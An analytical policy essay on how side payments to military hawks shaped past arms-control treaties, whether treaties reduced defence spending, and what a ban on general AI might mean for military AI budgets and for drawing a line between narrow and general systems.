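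Nixon also made concessions to Senate hawks. He backed an amendment by one of them, the Democrat Henry Jackson, that called for equal numbers in the next treaty. His administration purged the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, partly to please them. The purge weakened the officials most likely to press for wider limits next time.

### Carter and Senator Nunn

Carter promised in his inaugural address to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and then cancelled the B-1. Critics took the cancellation as proof that he was soft on defence. The bomber had been a concession to win support for an earlier treaty. By withdrawing it, Carter lost the trust it had earned and had to offer more to win support for the next treaty.

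After the 1978 elections, a White House official calculated that Carter needed the votes of 20 of the 24 undecided senators to ratify SALT II. The Joint Chiefs came to support the treaty fairly easily, but Jackson compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, and Howard Baker, the Republican leader, also opposed it. The White House turned to Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whose judgement on military matters other senators respected.

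Nunn wanted more money for defence as a whole. In August 1979 he and two colleagues asked for the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year above inflation; Carter had requested 3 per cent. Over five years, a $100 billion budget would grow to about $116 billion at 3 per cent and about $128 billion at 5 per cent. Carter resisted in public, and three senators on the other side of the debate warned him not to violate the spirit of SALT by building arms it did not cover. On 12 December he announced an increase of around 4 per cent, which still did not satisfy Nunn. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on ratification.

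Carter was planning to raise military spending before Nunn made any demand, so the bargain can account for only about one percentage point of the growth he announced. Even that is uncertain, because the seizure of American hostages in Iran in November had already strengthened the case for a larger budget, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan alone would probably have led to an increase. Carter later said that Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion" to extract promises of higher spending.

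Nunn does not fit the theory perfectly. Kreps and colleagues measure hawkishness by senators' overall voting records, which place Nunn slightly to the left of the senator whose vote would have been decisive. But he had a reputation for being more conservative on defence than his overall record, so the flaw may be in the measure rather than the theory.

### Paying for a treaty that failed

In 1995 Clinton made six safeguards a condition of his support for a ban on all nuclear tests. Because the weapons laboratories could no longer be promised tests, the first safeguard promised them a "broad range of effective and continuing experimental programs" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards*). Computer models and laboratory experiments would show whether old warheads still worked. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs told the Senate that the chiefs supported ratification "with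 the safeguards package".

The Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999. Jesse Helms, who led the opposition, said his side had no problem with the safeguards. Opponents could accept the money and vote against the treaty because they expected, correctly, that the laboratories would be funded either way. Congress appropriated $68.9 billion for this work between fiscal years 1996 and 2008, about $5.3 billion a year and slightly more than presidents requested. By fiscal 2016, annual funding was $8.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016).

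The treaty cannot have been the main cause of this spending. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and Congress set up the laboratory programme by law in 1993, three years before Clinton signed the ban. The budget also covers upkeep of the arsenal, which would have been expensive under any policy. The halt in testing is a more likely cause of the new lasers and supercomputers, and it was a kind of limit even without a treaty. Clinton's safeguards then gave the laboratories a presidential promise to cite when they asked for money.

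### New START

In 2002 George W. Bush signed a treaty with Russia to reduce each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. The Senate approved it unanimously. Obama's New START set a limit of 1,550, but by some estimates it cut less, because it counted each bomber as one warhead. Obama needed at least nine Republican votes and had to work much harder than Bush to get them.

Obama administration officials spoke or met with Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Senate Republican, at least 30 times about the New START treaty. When Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised $80 billion for nuclear modernisation. After Republicans gained seats in that November's elections, he added $4.1 billion, for a total of about $85 billion over ten years. Kyl still withdrew his support, but Bob Corker, another Republican, endorsed the treaty with the same package in place, and the Senate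 approved it by 71 votes to 26.

Obama agreed that some modernisation was necessary but said that the $80 billion was more than he would have preferred, though nobody has shown by how much. Some of the work was overdue. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service described a warhead plant that still ran on steam equipment from 1954. The $4.1 billion, about 5 per cent of the package, is the part most clearly tied to votes, because Obama added it after the election, while the treaty was awaiting approval.

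Senators also had reasons to hesitate over New START that were unrelated to Obama's reputation as a dove. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and the treaty needed a new inspection system, whereas Bush's 2002 treaty had relied on one the Senate had already approved.

### Why Moscow did not object

Kreps and colleagues find that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the weapons increases that Carter and Obama offered their generals alongside arms control treaties. They take this as a sign that both sides expected arms control to stimulate work on other weapons, and valued treaties partly because they made the rival's forces easier to plan for.

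Soviet leaders may also have had to satisfy their own military. Miller recounts that Soviet officials privately told the Carter administration that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" to get the Vladivostok agreement of 1974. If Soviet leaders were making similar concessions at home, they had little reason to complain about American ones. This is a guess, because little is known about the Soviet side of these bargains. A government can also choose not to complain about a rival's new weapons and quietly match them.

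If Moscow did accept the increases, side payments did not endanger the treaties, and negotiators had no strong reason to prevent them. A rival that objected could have insisted on capping other military activities, which would have ruled out some side payments but might also have lost the president the votes needed to ratify.

### A bargain over general AI

A comparable bargain over general AI can only be inferred from these nuclear cases. The safeguards of 1963 are the most useful model, because they protected research as well as weapons. The armed forces could ask for a large programme of autonomous weapons as the equivalent of underground tests, and for an equivalent of the weapons laboratories in classified data centres where former general AI developers would work on narrow military systems. Better detection would mean more money for cyber units, which would search foreign networks for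 signs of hidden training runs and could also attack those networks.

The remaining safeguard, readiness to resume, would be the hardest to reconcile with a ban. In 1963 the Pentagon aimed to be able to restart some atmospheric tests within two months and the most complex within six. The equivalent for AI would be a stock of chips and a team that could begin a large training run at short notice. That would look to a rival much like preparing to break the agreement.

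The carve-outs in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues could serve as concessions to a defence ministry. In the summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar don't explicitly promise the armed forces anything. By the logic of the ratification premium, they would need a hawkish endorser more than most sponsors because they have a reputation as doves.

Any 34 senators could block a treaty with China, and in practice the defence specialists whom other senators follow would hold a veto. A domestic law such as the Sanders-Casar bill needs only a majority in each chamber and the president's signature, although 41 senators can usually block a vote. In either case, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies could badly hurt a ban's chances by testifying that it was unsafe.

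Beijing may not be as tolerant as Moscow was, because a classified data centre could train a forbidden model, whereas a new bomber could not be used to break a limit on missile silos. The treaty draft gives China a veto over carve-outs and the larger permitted training runs. Washington could therefore promise its generals drones, cyber staff and small models on its own, but it would need China's consent to promise them a large model for recognising targets.

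AI companies would also want something in return for a ban. Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups take part in debates over nuclear treaties, whereas many take part in debates over trade agreements. A ban on general AI would be more like a trade agreement, since companies and their investors would lose a great deal of money. Senators might also trust the companies' scientists to judge whether the ban was safe. A government could compensate the companies with tax relief or civilian research grants, which would not shift their work into weapons. Defence contracts would be tempting, though, because the same money could satisfy both the companies and the armed forces.

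## Did arms control cut total military spending?

The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* lists saving money as one of three main goals of arms control, along with making war less likely and less destructive. It adds that governments can use the money to promote their security in other ways. A treaty could therefore free a lot of money without shrinking the military budget.

The gross saving from a treaty is what the limited weapons would have cost without it, minus what the government still spends on them. The net saving also subtracts any extra military spending elsewhere that results from the treaty. Budgets show neither figure directly, because they record only what governments spent, not what they would have spent without the treaty.

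### The battleships that nobody finished

The best example of a treaty saving money is the Washington treaty of 1922, which Naval Gazing (2018) credits with cutting spending on warships. Falling naval budgets cannot prove this, because the First World War had just ended. A better test is to compare the ships the treaty cancelled with the ships navies built instead.

The United States made a gross saving of at least 385,000 tons, the tonnage of the 11 capital ships it gave up. If the Washington treaty caused all 180,000 tons of the 18 heavy cruisers that the London Treaty later allowed, the net saving was at least 205,000 tons. But if the navy would have built the ten cruisers proposed in 1920 anyway, the treaty caused only the other eight, and the net saving was at least 305,000 tons.

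The gross saving is harder to estimate, because Congress might not have paid for all 11 capital ships. The table shows the net saving in tons under different assumptions. A negative figure means the treaty increased shipbuilding.

| Share of the cancelled tonnage that Congress would have paid for | Net saving if the treaty caused all 18 cruisers | Net saving if it caused eight |
|---|---|---|
| All | 205,000 | 305,000 |
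| Half | 12,500 | 112,500 |
| None | −180,000 | −80,000 |

If the treaty was the reason for all 18 cruisers, it reduced shipbuilding overall only if Congress would otherwise have paid for at least 47 per cent of the cancelled tonnage. If it was the reason for eight, 21 per cent would have been enough. Tonnage is also an imperfect measure of spending. A ton of cruiser may not cost the same as a ton of battleship, and cancelling unfinished hulls could not recover the money the navy had already spent on them. But the table leaves out what navies saved on crews and fuel by scrapping older battleships.

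Governments had strong reasons to economise even without a treaty. According to a U.S. Navy history page, popular opposition to high defence spending made Britain, France and Italy open to a conference. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, and even newspapers that usually supported the navy demanded deep cuts in its budget.

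Britain's government had also promised that its navy would be at least as strong as any other. Without a treaty, it would have had to match the American building programme to keep that promise, and its leaders feared "overwhelming expenditure". The treaty let Britain keep its promise without that expense. But if Congress would have stopped the American programme anyway, Britain could have saved much of the money without a treaty.

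### American budgets after SALT I

The 1970s seem to offer a better case that treaties only shift military spending rather than cut it. The table uses Department of Defense figures for how much the department could commit each fiscal year, in billions of 2012 dollars. Strategic forces are mainly long-range nuclear weapons and defences against them. General-purpose forces include most of the army, the surface fleet and tactical aircraft. The total also includes reserves, training, supplies and other costs not shown separately.

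| Fiscal year | Strategic forces | General-purpose forces | Communications, intelligence and space | Research and development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 49.7 | 203.8 | 37.1 | 26.0 | 532.3 |
| 1972 | 39.1 | 137.4 | 30.0 | 28.7 | 426.0 |
| 1975 | 29.4 | 121.0 | 26.2 | 29.9 | 373.0 |
| 1979 | 25.5 | 146.0 | 24.1 | 29.4 | 391.7 |
| 1985 | 50.1 | 229.4 | 48.8 | 45.1 | 561.3 |
| 1991 | 30.1 | 201.4 | 48.3 | 41.5 | 516.5 |
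| 1994 | 14.3 | 139.4 | 46.8 | 35.4 | 401.1 |
| 1997 | 9.2 | 131.4 | 42.6 | 35.8 | 378.8 |

Between fiscal 1972, which ended about a month after Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I, and 1979, annual US spending on strategic forces fell by $13.6 billion. Over the same period, annual spending rose by $8.7 billion on general-purpose forces, $3.4 billion on the reserves and $0.7 billion on research. If SALT I caused all four changes, its net saving was less than $1 billion a year.

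But SALT I probably did not cause most of these changes. Strategic spending had already fallen by more than half in the ten years before the agreement, from $89.4 billion in 1962, as the United States finished building its first large missile force. It fell by about 6 per cent a year both from 1968 to 1972 and from 1972 to 1979. Because the decline did not speed up after 1972, there is little sign that the agreement produced even a gross saving.

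The Vietnam War had a much larger effect on the total. Between 1968 and 1975 the defence budget fell by 30 per cent. General-purpose forces, which did most of the fighting, accounted for just over half of the fall, and strategic forces for about an eighth. The later rise in general-purpose spending began only after 1975, so it looks more like a recovery after Vietnam than a result of SALT I.

The ABM Treaty more plausibly saved money, because it stopped something the Pentagon wanted to build. During the talks, the Department of Defense still listed Laird's full 12-site Safeguard system as an option. Compared with that plan, the treaty's limit of two sites saved the cost of ten. Yet even *Special SALT BriefNotes May 1972* (1972), a set of points for defending the agreements, acknowledged that Congress would not fund the full system. If Congress would have paid for four sites at most, the treaty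 saved the cost of only two, and that money could still be spent on MIRVs or Trident.

Nixon did not expect a larger defence budget in any case. According to a transcript from the Office of the Historian, he told his secretary of state, William Rogers, that there wasn't "a prayer" of a crash programme to increase it, because "the pull is all in the other direction". The Defense Department recounts that in the autumn of 1972 Kissinger doubted Congress would pay for enough missiles and bombers to reach a ceiling set at the Soviet level. If he was right, that ceiling would not have saved the United States any money.

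Limits on launchers alone did little to restrain American spending, which then rose sharply while both countries still kept roughly to the SALT ceilings. Strategic spending doubled between 1979 and 1984, and by 1985 the total defence budget was 43 per cent higher than in 1979.

It is much harder to tell whether SALT saved the Soviet Union money. Its published defence budget left out most military spending, so outsiders had to estimate the total. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to defence, mainly because it had underestimated what Soviet weapons cost to make. In 1983 it concluded that spending since 1976 had grown only about half as fast as it had thought. The slowdown came soon after SALT I, which may have contributed to it, but the Soviet economy was slowing too. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Arms control total warhead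 numbers defence expenditure* (2021) puts Soviet military spending in the 1980s at 15 per cent of GDP, compared with just over 6 per cent in the United States.

### What happened when the rivalry ended

The largest cuts came at the end of the Cold War. Between 1985 and 1997, American spending on strategic forces fell by 82 per cent and the total defence budget fell by a third. The superpowers signed several major arms treaties in the same period, including the INF Treaty of 1987 and START I, a 1991 agreement to reduce long-range nuclear weapons.

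The timing suggests that the treaties were not the main cause. American strategic spending had fallen by 40 per cent by fiscal 1991, the year START I was signed. The treaty took effect in December 1994, during fiscal 1995, and nearly nine-tenths of the fall between 1985 and 1997 had happened by fiscal 1994. Governments can cut forces in anticipation of a treaty, so START I may have contributed before it took effect. But general-purpose forces, which it did not cover, accounted for more than half of the fall in the total budget.

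The European Parliamentary Research Service attributes the reduction in nuclear weapons partly to START I and partly to lower tension and Russia's economic crisis. In 1991 and 1992, both sides unilaterally eliminated thousands of warheads outside the treaties. The events that made defence spending less urgent also made it easier to agree on limits.

Treaties might still have saved money indirectly by helping to reduce tension. The INF Treaty came two years before the Berlin Wall fell, and its inspections may have made each government less suspicious of the other. But budget data cannot separate that effect from the many other reasons relations improved. *Military Spending, the Peace Dividend, and Fiscal Adjustment* (2001) raises a similar problem with studies of the "peace dividend", the money governments saved as tensions eased. These studies usually counted the whole fall in military spending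 without isolating the part due to lower tension.

Some kinds of spending were cut much less than others. Between 1985 and 1997, US spending on research and development fell by 21 per cent, and on communications, intelligence and space by 13 per cent, while spending on strategic forces fell by more than four-fifths. In the 1970s, too, research spending held steady while the total fell. Since the United States protected research in both periods, continued spending on military software under a shrinking defence budget might not be the result of a ban on general AI.

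### The statistical studies

Few studies have tested the effect of arms control on military spending across many treaties. *Military Buildups and Arms-Control Agreements* (Koubi, 1994) examined the periods before and after agreements, using data from 1816 to 1992. States tended to agree on limits when their military build-ups were already slowing. After an agreement, spending was lower only in the short run, but international conflict became significantly less frequent.

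*Arms control agreements*, a University of Rochester thesis that covers treaties from 1816 to 1987, reached similar results. It compared "peace" treaties, which limited the quantity or quality of weapons, with "war" treaties, which set humanitarian rules for fighting. Military spending usually fell shortly before a peace treaty and rose shortly before a war treaty. Both kinds seemed to restrain spending for about three years, and then build-ups resumed.

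The war treaties are a useful comparison because rules for the conduct of war need not reduce weapons purchases. If spending was restrained after them too, limits on weapons may not explain the restraint after peace treaties. A general easing of tension or the end of a war could restrain spending after either kind of treaty. The lack of a lasting fall doesn't prove that treaties had no effect, since spending might have risen faster without them. Because the two studies cover nearly the same years, their agreement adds less confidence than two independent results would.

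Together with the American budgets, these studies suggest that treaties and military spending both depend on the state of the rivalry. Particular treaties may still have saved money, and the Washington treaty probably did if at least half of the cancelled battleships would otherwise have entered service. The evidence that treaties merely reallocate money is weaker than the 1970s figures first suggest, because the largest shifts in spending had other causes.

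If a ban on general AI followed Koubi's pattern, states would sign it when their military competition was already slowing, and that slowdown alone might lower defence budgets for a few years. Two governments that signed during a military build-up would have less reason to cut spending. The ban itself would also save them little public money, because companies pay for most work on general AI. Defence ministries that wanted to hire those companies' engineers would have to find the money elsewhere in their budgets or ask for more.

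## What do states spend on military AI now?

To tell whether a ban on general AI had shifted spending into narrow military AI, analysts would need to know how much states were already spending on it and how fast that spending was growing. The United States publishes the most detail, and its spending plans changed sharply in 2026.

### The American budget

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had $1,009 billion for fiscal 2026. It asked for $1,450 billion for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) allots $54 billion of the request to autonomous and remotely operated systems, $20.6 billion to defences against drones, $58.5 billion to AI and the networks that link commanders to weapons, and $20.5 billion to cyber operations and security.

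A year earlier the department had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Its combined request rose about four and a half times in one year, with no ban on general AI in place.

Some reports made the rise look far steeper. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that tests and integrates drones, received $225.9 million in 2026, and the request for 2027 was $54.6 billion. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the 2027 figure covers all unmanned efforts, including training and upkeep. Much of the increase may therefore be money for older programmes that was previously listed elsewhere in the budget.

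Most of the money also depends on a separate bill. Only $1 billion of the group's request is in the ordinary budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The rest would come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how much the totals depend on reconciliation.

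| Purpose | 2026 request | 2027 request | 2027 request without reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 13.4 | 54.0 | 14.8 |
| Defences against drones | 3.1 | 20.6 | 6.2 |
| AI and command networks | No comparable figure | 58.5 | At most 12.5 |

Excluding reconciliation funding, the department's request for autonomous systems is only about 10 per cent higher than the year before, if it defined them the same way in both years.

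Congress seems unlikely to provide the full sum. In July House Republicans proposed $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, compared with the $350 billion the White House wanted, and the Senate did not vote on a plan before the November elections (Mesa, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*, 2026). Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Senators moved some of the money into the ordinary budget instead. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* highlights $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. If that comes on top of the $1 billion already in the ordinary budget, the group would get about $4 billion, which is nearly 18 times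 what it had before but a small part of what it asked for.

In October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he wanted roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money to build millions of autonomous weapons. This is probably the same money as the $53.6 billion requested for his department's Drone Dominance programme, because the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes that sum in the reconciliation request. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) treats the two as separate, but adding them would probably count the same money twice.

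Money takes time to reach contractors after Congress approves it. The department had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation funds almost a year after they became law, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A large sum approved in 2026 could therefore still be raising drone production in 2028, and an analyst might wrongly attribute the rise to a ban signed in 2027.

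Money for drones may also come from other weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that the department could give up some of its "exquisite weapons" to buy cheap autonomous ones if reconciliation failed (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Drone spending would then rise at the expense of aircraft or missiles, for reasons unrelated to general AI.

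### Is AI one per cent of the defence budget?

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, disputes that there is an AI arms race. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025, he estimated that AI accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He thinks the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", in which the side whose military learns to use AI best will win.

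Rodriguez's summary of the interview gives the figure without defining AI, and the amount depends heavily on the definition. For a drone that recognises tanks, AI spending could include only the cost of the trained model, the cost of the whole drone, or the cost of the entire unit that flies it. The next table applies several definitions to the 2027 request. Each row adds to the one above it, and the totals assume that no programme appears under two headings.

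| What counts as AI | Billions of dollars | Share of the request |
|---|---|---|
| AI and command networks, without new data centres | 12.5 | 0.9% |
| With new data centres | 58.5 | 4.0% |
| With autonomous and remotely operated systems | 112.5 | 7.8% |
| With defences against drones | 133.1 | 9.2% |
| With cyber operations and security | 153.6 | 10.6% |

Scharre's estimate was reasonable for 2025 under a narrow definition of military AI spending. The 2026 request for autonomous systems alone was 1.3 per cent of that year's budget, but most of that money buys machines, many of which people control remotely. The estimate would be out of date if Congress funded the department's new $46 billion data centre project, which the department calls its AI Arsenal.

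The wider definitions overstate how much is spent on AI itself. Of the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, $16.9 billion would go to unmanned systems, $14.4 billion to defences against them, $13.5 billion to logistics, and $4.3 billion to training people and related support. Only $4.5 billion, about 8 per cent, is for the software and interfaces that let machines work together. The Army's earlier plan to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion works out at less than $3,000 each, which leaves little for sophisticated AI.

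The department's labels are not consistent either. Its overview describes the $58.5 billion as "AI" in one chapter and as AI plus command networks in another. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* found only $4.2 billion for the AI Arsenal in the tables of equipment purchases. The rest must be in other accounts, probably research. Another $2.4 billion, for "AI-enabled deterrence", is classified.

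A small share of the budget doesn't rule out an arms race. Rivals can race to build a new weapon while their total spending falls, as they did with ironclads and the Dreadnought. The Pentagon says it wants "to win the AI arms race", and its budget request includes a new AI data-centre programme, which had no funding in 2025 or 2026.

### China and other countries

China publishes its total defence budget but not its spending on military AI, so researchers have estimated that spending from contracts. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University, examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was about 0.9 per cent of China's official defence budget, close to the share Scharre gives for the United States. But the estimate is six years old and covers only what China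 disclosed, so a sudden rise after a ban could go unnoticed for years.

Chinese companies also put general models into military machines. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled an autonomous vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's V3 model is at three times the draft treaty's training limit.

Russia keeps much of its military budget secret, and no comparable figure exists for it. Ukraine is more open about its drones, and its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025 for around $2.6 billion, or less than $600 each. Scharre told Rodriguez that people still steered most of the drones at the front by remote control and that the drones did not cooperate with one another. Ukraine's drone budget is therefore a poor measure of its AI spending, though it could quickly become a better one if cheap guidance software spreads.

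Israel relies more on software. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen to nearly 200 times its level before Hamas's October 2023 attack. European spending is spread across national budgets. The European Union's common defence fund spends roughly €1 billion a year on all defence research and development. Helsing, a German company that makes AI-guided drones, raised €600 million from private investors in a single round in 2025.

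American plans are far larger than any of these. The $53.6 billion requested for Drone Dominance is more than the military budget of Israel or South Korea, according to *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets*. An international comparison of military AI spending therefore depends mostly on how much of that request Congress approves.

### Companies spend far more

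Private companies spend much more on general AI than any defence ministry spends on all AI. By February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had announced plans for roughly $650 billion of capital spending that year, mostly on data centres. That is about 11 times the Pentagon's request for AI and command networks, and about 50 times that request without the AI Arsenal. The comparison is rough because the data centres also serve ordinary cloud customers and the total includes other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

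Even so, a tenth of that sum would be $65 billion, more than the United States requested for all its autonomous systems, so a ban that moved a small share of private effort into weapons could transform the military sector. But companies build data centres because they expect customers to pay for using them, and a ban would not give defence ministries $65 billion to spend.

The Pentagon's direct contracts with the developers of frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, have been small. In July 2025 it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is less than 0.1 per cent of the 2026 defence budget. The value of these contracts understates how much the military gains from general AI, because the models it is buying access to cost their developers far more to build.

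### Narrow, general and combined systems

Military AI spending goes to narrow AI, general models and systems that combine the two, though much of it is hard to classify. Drones and defences against them account for $74.6 billion of the 2027 request, and most of the AI in them is narrow. The armed forces get general models through GenAI.mil, which offers the latest commercial models to the whole department. Systems that combine the two include the Maven Smart System, a program for analysing targets. The department wants $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network for directing fire.

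The remaining $56 billion or so could serve either kind of AI. It includes $6.8 billion to build AI into existing weapons and office work, $2.2 billion for research, and $46 billion for the AI Arsenal, which would consist of government-owned supercomputers in hardened data centres, with smaller units near the front. The same data centre can train a model to recognise ships or one that converses about anything.

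Maven is an example of these combined systems. The Pentagon started it in 2017 for the narrow task of finding vehicles and people in drone video. It now combines satellite images, radar tracks and other reports on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, an officer checks them, and the software helps match each target with a unit that can strike it. Probasco (2024) found in *Building the Tech Coalition* that about 20 soldiers using Maven could do targeting work that took more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

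Palantir, Maven's main contractor, later built Claude, Anthropic's general model, into the system. Unlike image recognition, a general model can summarise hundreds of written reports, answer an officer's questions about them and draft a ranked list of targets. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that American forces had used Maven with Claude to suggest and rank targets in the war with Iran.

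Probasco's result came before Claude was part of Maven, so most of the staff savings did not depend on a frontier model. If a ban removed Claude and every similar model, Maven would probably still find and track targets well. It would lose some of its ability to interpret text, and officers would have to read more themselves. Whether a treaty would treat such a system as narrow is a separate question.

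### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon has already tried to stop using one of these models, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which shuts it out of military contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws to make the designation.

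In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The majority accepted the argument that a supplier able to influence its models after delivery could endanger military operations.

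On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the Pentagon did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that companies could now be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label still stood on 20 November, when Morse's article appeared.

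The dispute is evidence that the Pentagon can cope without one leading model while others are for sale. It is much weaker evidence that the Pentagon could cope without any of them, because Google, OpenAI and xAI could replace at least some of what Claude did. A ban on general AI would simultaneously stop all of them from training better models. The dispute also gives the armed forces a reason to want their own models and data centres, which no supplier can restrict.

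### A request to pause codebreaking research

General models can also matter to a government that has not paid for them. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. Faisal adds that the Financial Times traced the agency's alarm to unpublished breakthroughs at the two companies. Nobody had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption.

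The companies published a joint statement on 5 December. They had told the government about weaknesses their research had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA has since disputed the reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

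Companies that sell general models have used them to find security weaknesses that an intelligence agency would want for itself. The $20.5 billion American cyber budget does not include this research. Scharre expects armed forces to adopt AI fastest in cyber operations, where no one has to build or transport a machine first. A ban on training new general models would slow these discoveries, but the models that have already found weaknesses would still exist.

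### What a ban would take away

A ban would therefore free engineers, money and chips for narrow military AI, but it would also take away general models that help people build and use narrow systems. For example, a team writing drone software can use a general model to write and test code, and an intelligence office can use one to sort reports.

Suppose 100 engineers work on drone software and general models make each of them 50 per cent more productive, so that they do as much as 150 engineers would without the models. If a ban removed the models and sent 20 more engineers to the team, its output would fall from 150 to 120. The team would need 50 extra engineers to maintain its output. An analyst who counted staff or salaries would report displacement of 20 per cent, although the team was producing a fifth less.

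The numbers are invented. The loss would be smaller under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, which lets owners keep running existing models. The team would keep its 50 per cent gain, producing as much as 180 engineers without models, and would miss only the further gains from newer models. The loss would therefore be small at first and grow each year. A ban that also restricted the use of existing models would take the tools away at once, and so would slow development of the permitted weapons more.

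The AI Arsenal would lose much of its purpose under either version. Scher and colleagues' draft limits any training run to 10^24 operations. If half of the Arsenal's $46 billion went on chips at the prices and speeds they assume, the chips could together perform that many operations in about 23 minutes. The United States would have to leave most of that capacity idle, use it to run existing models, or divide it among a very large number of small military models.

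## Can a treaty hold a line between narrow and general AI?

A ban on general AI works only if governments can tell a general system from a narrow one. If the distinction is vague, a defence ministry can call a general model a planning aid and keep developing it. Its spending would then look like a shift to narrow military AI, even though the ministry was still in the race the treaty banned. American and Soviet negotiators had similar trouble in the 1970s with a bomber that Moscow called medium-range and many Americans considered intercontinental.

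### The Backfire bomber

SALT II put heavy bombers, which could fly between the United States and the Soviet Union, under the same ceiling as long-range missiles. The ceiling, set at 2,400 at Vladivostok, was to fall to 2,250 by 1981. Medium bombers did not count toward it. The Soviet Tu-22M, which NATO called Backfire, could plausibly be classed as medium or heavy. Once the Soviet Union reached the ceiling, it would have had to give up a missile or another bomber for each Backfire that counted as heavy.

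The Space Review explains that the Backfire's classification depended on how much fuel it could carry, which determined its range. American satellites gathered data on the bomber throughout the 1970s, but CIA and military analysts disagreed about what the data meant, and the military's conclusions were more alarming. MiGFlug's *The Bomber That Won by Being Good Enough* quotes an October 1972 intelligence estimate in which every agency except the Air Force thought the bomber was best suited to targets in Europe and Asia. The Air Force thought it could attack other continents too.

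In-flight refuelling made the question harder. According to Air Force Magazine (2015), the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the Backfire could carry out intercontinental strikes once it had a refuelling probe, a pipe for taking on fuel from a tanker aircraft. In an essay on President Carter's arms control policy, Oyos writes that some Americans claimed a modified Backfire could reach most targets in the United States and wanted the treaty to limit it as an intercontinental weapon.

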